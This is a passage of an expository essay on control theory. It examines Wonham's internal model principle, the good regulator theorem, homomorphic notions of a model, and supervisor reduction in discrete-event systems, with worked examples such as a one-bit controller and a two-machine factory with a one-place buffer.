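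To make this general, Wonham introduces parameters μE for the exosystem, μP for the plant and μC for the controller, and he requires stability, perfect regulation and detectability for every combination of them. Suppose that in the settled loop the plant is at p(w) and the controller at c(w) when the exosystem is at w. After a change of parameters the three are at R(μE)w, S(μP)p(w) and T(μC)c(w), where R, S and T describe the shifts. If F is the controller's update as a function of all three states, the settled loop must satisfy

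F(R(μE)w, S(μP)p(w), T(μC)c(w)) = T(μC)c(αE(w)).

Neither μE nor μP appears on the right-hand side. Wonham then assumes what he calls rich parameter perturbation, which means that for each fixed w, varying μE takes R(μE)w through all the exosystem's states, and varying μP takes S(μP)p(w) through all the plant's states. Since the right-hand side stays the same, F cannot depend on the state of the exosystem or the plant, so the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The feedback condition therefore holds on the attractor for every choice of parameters, and the earlier proof then shows that the controller contains an internal model.

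Because the map R is invertible and commutes with αE, a perturbation moves the exosystem to a neighbouring trajectory without changing its dynamics. The linear theory restricts perturbations in the same way.

Rich parameter perturbation, taken literally, is too strong a condition. Treat y, the quantity the plant subtracts from d, as the plant's state, so that A's update is x2' = x1 + d − y. If the exosystem and y both grow by a factor of 1.2, the error stays at zero and A's next state doesn't change, as the argument requires. But Wonham's two parameters vary independently, so the equation would also have to hold with d = 1.2 and y = 1. The error is then 0.2, and A responds to it, so the equation fails. A controller that satisfied the equation for every combination would not respond to errors in any of its settled states, so it could never catch up with a signal it started out of step with.

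The difficulty can be avoided with a weaker assumption, that the perturbations only need to produce the combinations of exosystem and plant states in which the error is zero. The same reasoning then shows that the controller does not respond to the outside when the error is zero, which is the feedback condition, but can still respond at other times. One would still have to check in each application that the perturbations are varied enough. Assertion 2 is therefore better supported for linear systems, where Francis and Wonham proved it with explicit conditions, than for bare sets.

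### Noise within a tolerance

Many regulators aim to keep the error within a margin rather than at exactly zero. A thermostat, for instance, keeps a room within a degree or so of the wanted temperature. Baltieri and colleagues object that the feedback condition fails when a controller works by error feedback in the presence of noise and the target set includes a margin around the reference. The controller has to keep reacting to the noise to hold the system inside the margin, so its next state depends on more than its present state, even though regulation is succeeding.

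The discrete integrator illustrates the objection. Suppose the disturbance d stays the same or moves up or down by 1 at each step, and errors of size 1 or less are acceptable. With a gain of 1, the integrator's state z copies the previous value of d, so the error never exceeds 1 from step 1 onwards and regulation succeeds. But when z = 5, both d = 5 and d = 6 are within the tolerance, and the integrator stays at 5 in the first case but moves to 6 in the second, which violates the feedback condition.

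No controller can run autonomously within the tolerance, because its present state would fix its output two steps ahead. A disturbance that starts at 5 could by then be anywhere between 3 and 7, and no single output is within 1 of both 3 and 7.

Shrinking the target set to e = 0 restores the feedback condition, because the integrator holds its value when the error is zero. But perfect regulation then fails, because the noise keeps pushing the error away from zero. Either choice of target set violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

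Wonham's setting is deterministic, so noise can enter it only through an exosystem whose state determines all future noise. The feedback condition would then require the controller to predict that noise, which an ordinary integrator cannot do.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the assumption is "quite a strong" one and that many control strategies violate it. Their objection doesn't affect the proof, but it means the theorem doesn't cover a large share of practical regulators. A defender could divide the disturbance into a regular part and a noisy remainder, and look for a copy of the regular part alone. For a car on a hill in gusty wind, the regular part would be the constant slope. This seems a reasonable way to think about cruise control, but it requires an approximate theorem, and Wonham's relies on exact equalities at every step.

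### Does the required invariant set exist?

The theorem depends heavily on the map i, because i makes the settled loop a function of the exosystem's state. Baltieri and colleagues call the corresponding assumption, that each exosystem state in the attractor belongs to exactly one joint state, "arguably the core" of Hepburn and Wonham's version of the principle, and it is also the one they find hard to motivate.

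Adding a counter to controller A can make the theorem inapplicable, even if the counter affects nothing else. If the counter repeatedly cycles through 0, 1 and 2, the controller regulates as well as before and still contains its two equations. But each exosystem state now occurs with three different counter readings, and the settled loop runs through a single cycle of twelve joint states. A map i with the required properties would have to send the exosystem's four states to a cycle of length four, and no such cycle exists. If the counter instead alternates between 0 and 1, there are two cycles of length four, but neither attracts every trajectory. In both cases, the theorem applies only if the analyst leaves the counter out of the description.

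In *On Exosubsets and Internal Models*, Sain (1978) examined whether the required invariant set, which he called the exosubset, can be constructed directly from descriptions of the plant, the exosystem and the controller. His attempt indicated that its existence is "a non-trivial question". It also showed that it matters whether the regulator's states are described as a product or as a coproduct. A joint state in a product lists one state for every component, while a state in a coproduct belongs to only one component. For linear systems with finitely many components, the two constructions coincide, and the exosystem's state space sits inside the joint one with every other component set to zero. Bare sets do not allow this embedding because they have no zero state for the other components.

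In a stable linear loop, the settled controller and plant are fixed linear functions of w, so the invariant set always exists. This is not guaranteed in a nonlinear loop. Bin and colleagues explain that if the trajectories of a nonlinear loop remain bounded, they approach a compact invariant set called the steady-state locus. This set is the graph of a map from exosystem states to states of the plant and controller. The map may be set-valued, as it is for the counter, where it assigns three such states to each w. The map must be single-valued for each disturbance to lead to a unique steady response, which is what Wonham's i provides.

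Hepburn and Wonham extended the theorem to nonlinear systems on differentiable manifolds in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984). A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, such as the circle formed by a pendulum's possible angles. The assumptions are broadly the same as before: the error drives the controller, tracking becomes perfect as time goes to infinity, and a suitable observability condition holds. The controller must then incorporate a copy of the exosystem's dynamics. Because the error only has to vanish in the limit, this version also suits loops like the car's cruise control.

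Bin and colleagues say that Hepburn and Wonham's nonlinear results mainly concern step references, which jump to a new value and stay there. They credit Isidori and Byrnes, and Huang and Rugh, with extending the results to general exosystems. In the later theory, a controller that measures only the error must still generate the input that the plant needs when the error is zero. Bin and colleagues therefore call its internal model a model of this input, u(w), rather than of w.

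With a nonlinear plant, the outside signal and the input needed to cancel it can have quite different dynamics. If the error is w1² − u, keeping it at zero under the four-state signal requires u to alternate between 1 and 0, and a two-state component can generate that input. A controller that uses only this component never distinguishes (1, 0) from (−1, 0), so detectability fails and Wonham's theorem guarantees a copy of only the two-state observable factor.

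A plant can also require an input more complicated than the disturbance. Suppose the disturbance is cos t and the required input is cos³t, which equals (3 cos t + cos 3t)/4. A linear controller then needs a second oscillator at three times the frequency. The modes of this oscillator are additional content under the linear definition but not under Wonham's. In the settled loop, the two oscillators together pass through one closed cycle of states in step with the exosystem, with one controller state for each exosystem state. They therefore form an isomorphic copy of the exosystem, even though half of their modes do not occur in it.

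## What counts as a model if detail may be lost?

Without detectability, a controller that meets Wonham's other assumptions still changes in step with the exosystem, but it may merge some of the exosystem's states. Whether it still contains a model then depends on how much detail a model may lose. An older theorem from cybernetics already allowed such losses. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulation requires modelling. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" on the result, since a brain that regulates well would have to model its environment. In the abstract, they describe the best regulators as isomorphic to what they regulate, but they prove only that there is a mapping, and a mapping can merge states.

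### Conant and Ashby's mapping

The theorem concerns three sets. S contains the system's possible states, R the regulator's possible actions and Z the outcomes, and each pair of a state and an action leads to one outcome. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the bird's flight and the gun's behaviour, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and the good outcomes in Z are those in which the shot hits. The states in S occur with fixed probabilities, and a conditional distribution p(R|S) describes the regulator by giving the probability of each action in each state.

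Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. It does not measure how close the outcomes are to a goal. If the error is d − u, a regulator that always outputs u = d − 5 holds the error at 5, so the entropy is 0.

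The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. If it used one action more often and the other less, the probabilities of the two outcomes would become more unequal, and the entropy would fall. With only two outcomes, for instance, going from 50:50 to 75:25 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.81. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome. This leaves a function h from S to R, which assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

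For the four-state signal, suppose the error is |d| − |u|, the regulator can output −1, 0 or 1, and all four states are equally likely. Of the 81 functions from states to outputs, four keep the error at zero. They output 0 when d is 0, and either 1 or −1 in each of the other two states. A regulator that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 whenever |d| = 1 also keeps the error at zero, but its output is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore shows only that some good regulators are models, whereas its title says that all of them are.

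The mathematician John Baez had already complained in a 2016 blog post that Conant and Ashby's paper does not clearly state its theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that p(R|S) gives the regulator direct access to the state of the system. A regulator that only passes this state on would count as a model, however complex the system is. So would a regulator that always does the same thing, because a constant function is also a function of the state.

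*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) illustrates the theorem with a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature and heats or cools the room accordingly. An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature of the room instead, so it has no direct access to S.

The mapping also doesn't predict anything. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a function from states to actions is called a policy. "Model-free" methods learn good actions without learning how one state leads to the next. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) compares Conant and Ashby's model to a simplified version of the task that keeps only the best action for each state, and finds the model not much different from what model-free methods already learn.

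Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" gave them a lot of freedom. After listing several kinds of isomorphism, they remark that it might seem "one could make practically any assertion one likes" and that one could then choose definitions that make it true.

Conant and Ashby also considered error feedback primitive, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. Their example is a cow, whose brain triggers extra heat production when its blood temperature falls. In a stream of icy air, however, the cow's skin senses the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. In the internal model principle, error feedback can still reduce the error to exactly zero, because the exosystem's whole future follows from its starting state. Once the controller matches the exosystem's state, it can keep following it. In Conant and Ashby's theorem, S has probabilities but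 no update map, so the regulator has no determined future to follow.

### A memory that has to hold a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages, first giving the regulator an input X instead of the state S. If X determines S, the output of the simplest optimal regulator is still a function of S, although the regulator need not compute S as an intermediate step.

If X gives only partial information, Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility. The regulator's output is then a function of the posterior, the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would assign to the states of the system after seeing X. Two inputs that lead to the same posterior present the same decision problem, so a regulator that doesn't vary its output needlessly gives the same output for both.

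These changes show only that the regulator is equivalent to one that uses a model. To show that it must store a model, Wentworth splits the information into two rounds. The regulator sees X, keeps a summary M, then sees a second input Y and acts. Y determines which task, or "game", the regulator faces. Wentworth assumes that M holds as little information as optimal play allows. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that, whenever two values of X give different posteriors, at least one game requires different play after each. M must then match the posterior one to one. If M were the same for two different posteriors, the regulator would play some game suboptimally, and if M differed between inputs with the same posterior, it would hold more information than necessary.

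Suppose X reveals the state (w1, w2) of the four-state signal. If Y can set the task as matching either w1 or w2, M needs four values. If the only task is to match w1, three are enough, because (0, 1) and (0, −1) require the same output. If the only task is to match |w1|, two are enough. The variety of tasks thus determines how much detail the model keeps.

The requirement of minimal memory is just as important, because Wentworth's result does not apply to a regulator with memory to spare, which could store X unprocessed and act equally well. Wentworth was unsure whether the utility-based result carries over to entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) takes up the entropy version and allows for parts of the environment that the regulator cannot observe, and for outcomes that remain random even when the state and the action are known.

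The three-valued summary merges (0, 1) and (0, −1) but not their successors. This does not affect a single decision, but it means a regulator could not update the summary without measuring the signal again. A model that has to run by itself therefore cannot merge states in this way.

### A map that respects the dynamics

Baltieri and colleagues build this requirement into their definition. They take a system to have states, inputs and an update map that assigns a next state to each state and input. Let X now be the referent, the system that the model is about, and let M be the candidate model. A map of systems from X to M has two parts. The part μs turns a state of X into a state of M, and the part μi turns a state and an input of X into an input of M. For every state x and input i they must satisfy

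μs(updX(x, i)) = updM(μs(x), μi(x, i)),

where updX and updM are the update maps. This is the condition for a homomorphism with inputs added. The map makes M a model of X if μs reaches every state of M and if, for each x separately, μi reaches every input of M.

An autonomous system has, in effect, a single input that never varies. A model of it can therefore have only one input and must also be autonomous. The definition then reduces to that of a homomorphic image.

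The condition on inputs excludes some obvious candidates, such as the discrete integrator in its closed loop with a constant disturbance. One map of systems from the loop to the integrator sends each joint state (d, z) to the stored number z, with the error d − z as the input. But each joint state determines only one error, and the integrator could receive others. The integrator is therefore a model of the loop only where it runs without input.

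The map runs from the referent to the model, although people usually speak as if a model pointed to the world. The direction matters once the model loses detail. The two-state system that alternates between "d is not zero" and "d is zero" is an image of the four-state signal, but there is no homomorphism from the two-state system to the signal. Such a map would have to send a state that recurs after two steps to another state that recurs after two steps, and every state of the signal takes four. The map sends a set of possible outside states, called a fibre, to each state of the model. The fibre of "d is not zero" contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

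Wonham's map also goes from the exosystem to the controller. His theorem requires it to send different exosystem states to different controller states, while Baltieri and colleagues require only that theirs reach every state of the model. They compare their definition to coarse-graining and lumpability, two established ways of simplifying a system by grouping its states.

### The whole loop or the exosystem alone

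Their first theorem keeps three assumptions from Hepburn and Wonham's version of the principle: an autonomous exosystem acts on the loop of plant and controller, the loop has an attractor inside the target set, and the controller runs by itself there.

On the attractor, the controller is therefore a model of the whole loop, which includes the exosystem, the plant and the controller itself. The required map sends each joint state to its controller component. It reaches every controller state that occurs on the attractor, and it respects the dynamics because the controller's evolution there depends only on its own state.

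This argument doesn't use the fact that the attractor lies inside the target set. Regulation matters only indirectly, by explaining why a controller driven by the error would run by itself once the error is zero. The rest of the argument holds for any autonomous part of any system, because the state of the whole system always determines the state of each part.

This theorem still applies with the counter that made Wonham's theorem inapplicable. Controller A with an idle counter from 0 to 2 passes through twelve states, and so does the settled loop. The controller is therefore a model of the loop, but part of what it models is its own counter. Baltieri and colleagues present the inclusion of the controller as a new perspective on the principle, in which the model is embedded in what it models. However, the theorem doesn't separate what a controller must reflect about the outside world from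 what it reflects about itself.

Their second theorem does separate them, using a fourth assumption that the attractor is isomorphic to the part of the exosystem that occurs in it. Each of these exosystem states then belongs to exactly one joint state. Mapping each exosystem state to the controller's part of its joint state gives a homomorphism from the exosystem onto the controller's states. The controller is therefore a model of the exosystem, though it may merge exosystem states because Baltieri and colleagues do not assume detectability.

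They find this assumption hard to motivate. Successful regulation gives no reason to expect it, because the target set restricts only what affects the goal. If an ornament hangs from the car's mirror and swings without friction, the cruise control can hold the speed perfectly on a given slope wherever the ornament is in its swing, so one exosystem state belongs to many joint states. Wonham compares the exosystem to an orchestra and the rest of the loop to "an attentive but passive audience", but the exosystem does not determine the ornament's motion.

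Baltieri and colleagues consider the whole-loop theorem the stronger of their two results because it assumes less. They also think the fourth assumption should not be part of the definition of a model.

The conclusion about the exosystem would follow from a weaker assumption. The map exists whenever joint states with the same exosystem state also have the same controller state. The ornament doesn't violate this condition as long as its swinging doesn't affect the controller. The idle counter still does, because it is part of the controller.

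### A controller with one bit

In the nonlinear example from the theory of exact copies, a controller had to match w1², which equals |d| for the four-state signal. A complete controller for this task needs to store only one bit, p. It outputs p, so the error is |d| − p. If the error is zero, it flips p, and otherwise it leaves p unchanged. The table shows a run that starts with the wrong value of p.

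| Step | Disturbance d | Size of d | Bit p | Error | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Hold |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flip |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flip |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Flip |

The controller succeeds from every starting state. Since |d| alternates between 1 and 0, the controller corrects a wrong bit in one step by holding it and keeps a right bit right by flipping it. Of the eight joint states, the four with p = |d| form the attractor, and each state of the signal occurs in exactly one of them. At zero error the next value of p is always 1 − p, so the controller runs by itself. All four assumptions hold, and the map from (w1, w2) to |w1| makes the bit a model of the signal.

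The bit is not an exact copy of the signal, because detectability fails. The controller repeats the same sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0, forever from both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The bit exactly copies only the two-state observable factor, which Wonham's remedy substitutes for the exosystem. With this substitution the theorem holds, but the exosystem no longer describes the outside world alone, since it depends on what the controller distinguishes.

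The missing detail doesn't matter for this task because the sign of d doesn't affect the error. If the error were d − p instead, the same controller would eventually keep repeating the errors 0, 0, −2, −1.

The task therefore sets a lower limit on the detail that a model must keep. Once the controller runs by itself, its present state determines all its future outputs. If two exosystem states require different inputs to the plant, now or at any later step, the controller must be in a different state for each. The next table applies this to three tasks with the same signal. In each task, the controller's output must equal the quantity in the first column.

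| Quantity to match | Outputs needed from (1, 0) onwards | Controller states needed | States that may be merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 | None |
| Size of d | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | Those with the same size of d |
| w1² + w2² | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | All |

The permissive theorem alone guarantees only that the controller is some image of the exosystem. For the four-state signal, that image can be a cycle of four states, two states or one. When the controller has to match d itself, the exosystem's four states require four different output sequences, so even this theorem leads to an exact copy. Detectability then follows from the task and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

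### Models that carry no information

A system M with only one state, which never changes, is a homomorphic image of every autonomous system. The map that sends every state of a system to M's one state respects the dynamics, because updating before or after applying the map gives the same result, and it reaches every state of M because there is only one.

A perfect regulator can have just this model. In the last task in the table, w1² + w2² is 1 in every state of the signal, so a controller that always outputs 1 keeps the error at zero. This controller satisfies all four assumptions, and the second theorem correctly implies that it models the exosystem. But its single fibre contains all four outside states, so knowing its state doesn't rule out any of them.

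Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits trivial models, and they describe a more general kind, the uncoupled product. Suppose the states of X are pairs (m, f), where m is a state of M and f is a state of another system F. For autonomous systems, the model is trivial if the two parts update separately:

updX(m, f) = (updM(m), updF(f)).

A clock on the wall is in this sense a trivial model of the clock together with a pendulum in the next room. The map from the pair to the clock meets the definition, but the clock's state gives no information about the pendulum. Baltieri and colleagues stress that the model is trivial because the two parts update separately, not merely because the map keeps one half of a pair. The one-state model is the special case in which M has one state and F is the whole of X. As written, the equation also covers the opposite case, in which F has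 one state and M is an exact copy of X, so F needs at least two states if "trivial" is to mean uninformative.

With that proviso, the one-bit controller's model of the four-state signal is not trivial. If the signal were a product of the bit and another part, that part would also have two states. Both parts would then return to their starting states after two steps, but the signal takes four.

The result is different for a six-state signal d that repeats the values 1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. The same controller still matches |d|, and its bit records whether the step number is even or odd. The six states are a product of this bit and a counter that repeats every three steps, and the two update separately. By Baltieri and colleagues' criterion, the bit is now a trivial model because it gives no information about the counter. But the controller can still use it to determine whether d is zero, which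 is all the task requires.

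## What does a discrete-event supervisor model?

A controller that stores one bit can match |d| because the task never requires the sign of d. Engineers who control discrete-event systems, such as factories and communication protocols, deliberately leave out information the task doesn't require. These systems change state only when an event occurs, such as a machine finishing a part. The engineers first compute a large controller and then merge as many of its states as the task allows.

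*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, describes a discrete-event system by an automaton with a set of states, a set of events, an initial state and a transition function δ. When event σ occurs in state x, the next state is δ(x, σ). The function is partial because most states allow only some events. An idle machine, for example, can start a job but cannot finish one. When a state allows several events, the automaton does not specify which occurs next, and it usually ignores timing.

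A supervisor watches the events and can forbid only the controllable ones, such as starting a machine. Once a machine is running, the supervisor cannot stop it from finishing or breaking down, so these events are uncontrollable. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, use the word "supervisor" because a supervisor only disables events, whereas a controller normally forces something to happen. A supervisor that forbids every controllable event is often safe but useless. The goal is therefore to find the supervisor that forbids as little as possible while keeping the system within its specification.

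### An internal model theorem without supervisors

Wonham helped to found both supervisory control and the theory of internal models. Section 1.5 of Wonham and Cai's *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2018) covers the internal model principle. It is in a chapter of algebraic preliminaries, well before the book introduces supervisors, and it presents the principle as an application of canonical factorization, the subject of the preceding section. The theorem is Wonham's set-theoretic one, which has a single update map for the whole loop and no events for a supervisor to forbid.

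Canonical factorization splits any function into two steps, first grouping the inputs by the function's kernel and then assigning each group its output. When the inputs are states of an automaton, the grouping is useful only if it is a *congruence*, meaning that if x and y are in the same group, then δ(x, σ) and δ(y, σ) are also in the same group, for every event σ. The groups then form a *quotient automaton*, in which σ leads from the group of x to the group of δ(x, σ). The congruence guarantees that σ leads to the same group whichever member of the starting group is used as x.

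For deterministic automata in which every event is possible in every state, quotients and homomorphic images are the same thing up to the names of the states. Sending each state to its group is a homomorphism onto the quotient. For the converse, let h be a homomorphism onto an automaton with transition function δ'. If h(x) = h(y), then

h(δ(x, σ)) = δ'(h(x), σ) = δ'(h(y), σ) = h(δ(y, σ)),

so grouping states by their value under h gives a congruence, and each group corresponds to exactly one state of the image. An autonomous system is the special case with a single event, "one step passes". Calling a model a quotient automaton therefore adds nothing to calling it a homomorphic image, as long as every event is always possible.

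This explains why the principle appears where it does in the book. Wonham's feedback condition is that grouping joint states on the attractor by their controller state gives a congruence. The controller states that occur there form the quotient. Detectability implies that each group has only one member, so the quotient is an exact copy.

The theorem does not apply to supervisors as it stands. Both the theorem and the setting of Baltieri and colleagues need an exosystem whose present state determines its future, but in a factory several different events may come next. The feedback condition also fails, because a supervisor has to change state when a machine delivers a part, even if everything is going to plan, and its present state does not determine when that will happen.

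Wonham hoped his scheme would lead to versions of the principle in more structured settings, such as bang-bang control, which switches an input between its extreme values. In their history of supervisory control, Wonham and colleagues acknowledge a debt to the geometric theory of linear regulators. The two theories share a design method, using feedback to construct subspaces in the linear theory and languages, which are sets of event sequences, in supervisory control. There seems to be no separate theorem that a good supervisor must contain an internal model, so the "discrete-event version" of the principle is better understood as an analogy based on the use of quotients in both theories.

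### A factory with a one-place buffer

A standard example, a small factory, shows how far the analogy holds. When machine 1 finishes a part, it puts the part in a buffer that holds only one. Machine 2 takes the part from the buffer when it starts. Each machine is either idle or working. The supervisor can prevent either machine from starting but not from finishing. The specification is that machine 1 never delivers to a full buffer and machine 2 never takes from an empty one.

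Two machines with two states each, and a buffer that is empty or full, give eight combinations. In two of them, machine 1 is working while the buffer is full. If machine 1 finished before machine 2 cleared the buffer, the supervisor could do nothing. The supervisor must therefore prevent both combinations by forbidding machine 1 to start when the buffer is full. The other six can all occur, and the full supervisor has one state for each. The last column lists only events that the machines could otherwise carry out.

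| Row | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Buffer | Events that can occur | Events forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | Idle | Empty | Start 1 | Start 2 |
| 2 | Working | Idle | Empty | Finish 1 | Start 2 |
| 3 | Idle | Working | Empty | Start 1, finish 2 | None |
| 4 | Working | Working | Empty | Finish 1, finish 2 | None |
| 5 | Idle | Idle | Full | Start 2 | Start 1 |
| 6 | Idle | Working | Full | Finish 2 | Start 1 |

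A supervisor with two states, "empty" and "full", allows exactly the same sequences of events as the full supervisor when connected to the machines. It moves from "empty" to "full" when machine 1 finishes and back when machine 2 starts, and no other event changes its state. In "empty" it forbids machine 2 from starting, and in "full" it forbids machine 1 from starting. Unlike the full supervisor, it also forbids machine 2 from starting in row 3, but this has no effect because machine 2 is already working.

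A supervisor that forbids as little as possible needs more than one state, because it must let machine 1 start in row 1 and prevent it from starting in row 5. Without the requirement to forbid as little as possible, one state is enough. A one-state supervisor that never lets either machine start also satisfies the specification, and its state carries no information.

### Which states can merge

The two-state supervisor is an example of supervisor reduction. In *A Generalized Theory on Supervisor Reduction*, Su and Wonham distinguish a supervisor's information about which events to allow from its record of how the plant has evolved. Part of that record is redundant because the plant carries the same information. Vaz and Wonham used this idea in 1986 to shrink supervisors, partly so that designers could understand them.

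States may share a class only if their decisions do not conflict, meaning that no state allows an event that another forbids. An event that the plant cannot produce in some state is neither allowed nor forbidden there, so it cannot cause a conflict. Some states are marked to represent completed tasks. If the plant's own marking does not distinguish two states in a class, the supervisor's marking must not distinguish them either. For each event, the successors of the states in a class must also all lie in a single class. Su and Wonham call a collection of classes that meets these conditions and includes every state a *control cover*. They prove that the supervisor built from such a cover produces the same behaviour as the original.

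In the factory, row 4 conflicts with no other row, since it forbids nothing and allows only uncontrollable events. Its own decisions would let it join either the empty-buffer class with row 1 or the full-buffer class with row 5, although rows 1 and 5 conflict with each other. The condition on successors rules out the full-buffer class. If row 4 joined row 6 in that class, the rows they lead to when machine 2 finishes would also have to share a class. Row 4 leads to row 2, which forbids machine 2 to start, and row 6 leads to row 5, which allows it.

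In other cases a state can belong to two classes. Suppose a supervisor lets an electric door open by day but not by night. The door cannot open during a power cut, and when the power returns the night rule always applies first. A full supervisor has the states "day", "night" and "no power". The "no power" state conflicts with neither of the others, so {day, no power} and {night, no power} form a control cover. A two-state supervisor built from this cover can keep whichever rule was in force when the power failed, because the rule has no effect until the power returns. The full supervisor's "no power" state can then correspond to either state of the smaller one, depending on what happened earlier.

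A map from the full supervisor's states to the small supervisor's cannot describe this arrangement, because it would have to assign "no power" to a single class. The small supervisor is therefore not a homomorphic image of the full one. If the classes do not overlap, the cover is a *control congruence*, and *On Preserving Observation Properties of the Reduced Supervisor in Discrete-Event Systems* (2017) notes that it then uniquely determines the reduced supervisor. A control congruence is still looser than an algebraic one. The class "empty" allows machine 1 to finish, though this event is impossible in two of the class's four states.

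Su and Wonham also prove a converse, which is the closest result in this theory to an internal model principle. From a plant and any supervisor for it, they construct a standard supervisor called SUPER, which is the six-state supervisor in the factory example. Every supervisor that produces the same behaviour and has no superfluous transitions or markings can be obtained from SUPER through a control cover. A successful supervisor is therefore a condensed form of an automaton that follows the whole loop. But the theorem takes the loop's behaviour as given and derives nothing from successful regulation, and the condensed form needs to retain only what the decisions and markings depend on.

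How much a supervisor retains beyond that depends partly on what can be computed. Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that a supervisor is easy to compute when it can observe every event, but that finding one with the fewest states is intractable. In 2004, Su and Wonham gave a fast method based on control congruences, which often finds a smallest supervisor but is not guaranteed to. A supervisor in use may therefore contain distinctions that its task does not require.

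### Machines, buffer or specification?

The two-state supervisor is not a model of the machines. When both machines are idle, the buffer may be empty or full, so the machines' states do not determine the supervisor's state. The supervisor's state does not determine the machines' states either, since "empty" is compatible with all four combinations of machine states. "Full" does imply that machine 1 is idle, but only because the supervisor has kept it idle.

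It fits the buffer much better, because the supervisor's state always equals the buffer's content and changes at the same events. So the supervisor holds an exact copy of the buffer while it is in charge. The supervisor is also a homomorphic image of the six-state loop, if a homomorphism only has to preserve the transitions that actually occur.

The specification is harder to separate from the buffer, because its automaton has the same two states. It permits machine 1 to deliver only when the buffer is empty and machine 2 to start only when the buffer is full. However, it also allows machine 1 to start while the buffer is full. If it were used directly as a supervisor, it would then have to stop machine 1 from delivering, which no supervisor can do. The two-state supervisor intervenes one event earlier, by preventing machine 1 from starting while the buffer is full. This rule for the "full"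 state is the only part of the supervisor that reflects the fact that machine 1 cannot be stopped from delivering once it has started, and no state represents that fact.

A small change to the factory would require the supervisor to track the machines as well as the buffer. Suppose that a second machine like machine 1 also feeds the buffer. If one feeder is working, the other must not start, because both would eventually deliver a part and the buffer has only one place. The supervisor now needs a third state, "part on the way", which records that one of the feeders is working, but not which one, since no decision depends on that. In this state it forbids the feeders to start, which it allows in "empty", and forbids machine 2 to start, which it allows in "full".

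The distinctions in a smallest supervisor therefore follow its decisions, and they need not match the parts into which an engineer would divide the plant. A plant can also have more than one smallest supervisor. Su and Wonham give an example with two, each with two states, in which the supervisor must forbid the events d1 and d2 after an event c. One of them puts the initial state in the same class as the state after c, because d1 and d2 cannot occur at the start. Its state therefore does not reliably show whether c has happened. In the original factory, however, the six rows can be condensed to two classes in only one way.

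In their other example, which is easier to interpret, water flows into a tank at a constant rate, and a supervisor controls a valve at the bottom to prevent the level from becoming extremely high. The supervisor they compute has four states and forbids something in only one of them. The reduced version has two states and forbids closing the valve when the water is high. It is a useful description of what the supervisor does, but as a model of the tank it doesn't distinguish a low level from a medium one.

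### A stricter match

Bisimulation, a notion from computer science, shows what these small supervisors leave out. A *bisimulation* between two automata is a relation between their states such that any two related states allow the same events, and each of those events takes them to related states. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

Suppose we relate each row of the factory to the supervisor state with the same buffer content. This relation meets the first requirement, because the two-state supervisor permits every event that occurs. It fails the second, because the supervisor permits machine 1 to finish in "empty", but in row 1 machine 1 is idle and cannot finish. On its own, the two-state supervisor would accept a sequence in which machine 1 finishes ten parts for machine 2 without ever starting, and only the machines rule this sequence out.

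A supervisor whose states had to be bisimilar to those of the loop would need at least six states, because each of the six rows allows a different set of next events and so no two are bisimilar. Such a supervisor would have to record whether each machine is working, and its state alone would show which events could come next. This added predictive information has no effect on control, since the two supervisors produce bisimilar loops once connected to the machines. Supervisor reduction preserves the behaviour of the loop, while a bisimulation between the supervisors would also preserve what can be learned about the plant from either supervisor alone.

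Whether two states are bisimilar depends on what counts as observable. If the only event is "one step passes", the four-state signal is bisimilar to a system with a single state, since both can always take another step. If bisimilar states must also have the same value of d, no two of the signal's states are bisimilar. Wonham's detectability condition requires that no two different states on the attractor be bisimilar when the observed value is the controller's state. His observable factor is the quotient obtained by merging all bisimilar states.

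For deterministic automata, two states are bisimilar exactly when they allow the same sequences of future events. This equivalence can fail for nondeterministic automata, in which one event can lead from a state to several others. Suppose one machine can either finish or break down after it starts, while in a second machine, whether the part has a hidden flaw determines the outcome at the moment of starting. The possible runs of both machines are "start, finish" and "start, break down". The machines are not bisimilar, because after starting, the first is in a state where both outcomes are possible, while the second is in a state where only one is. The same model can serve for both machines if it only has to match event sequences, but a bisimilar model must also represent when the outcome is settled.

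## What is a model when only trajectories count?

Unlike bisimulation, the behavioral approach to systems treats two systems with the same possible runs as the same system. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, the control theorist Jan Willems, who developed the approach, defines a system by the set of signals over time that it allows. He calls this set the system's behavior.

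### A system as a set of signals

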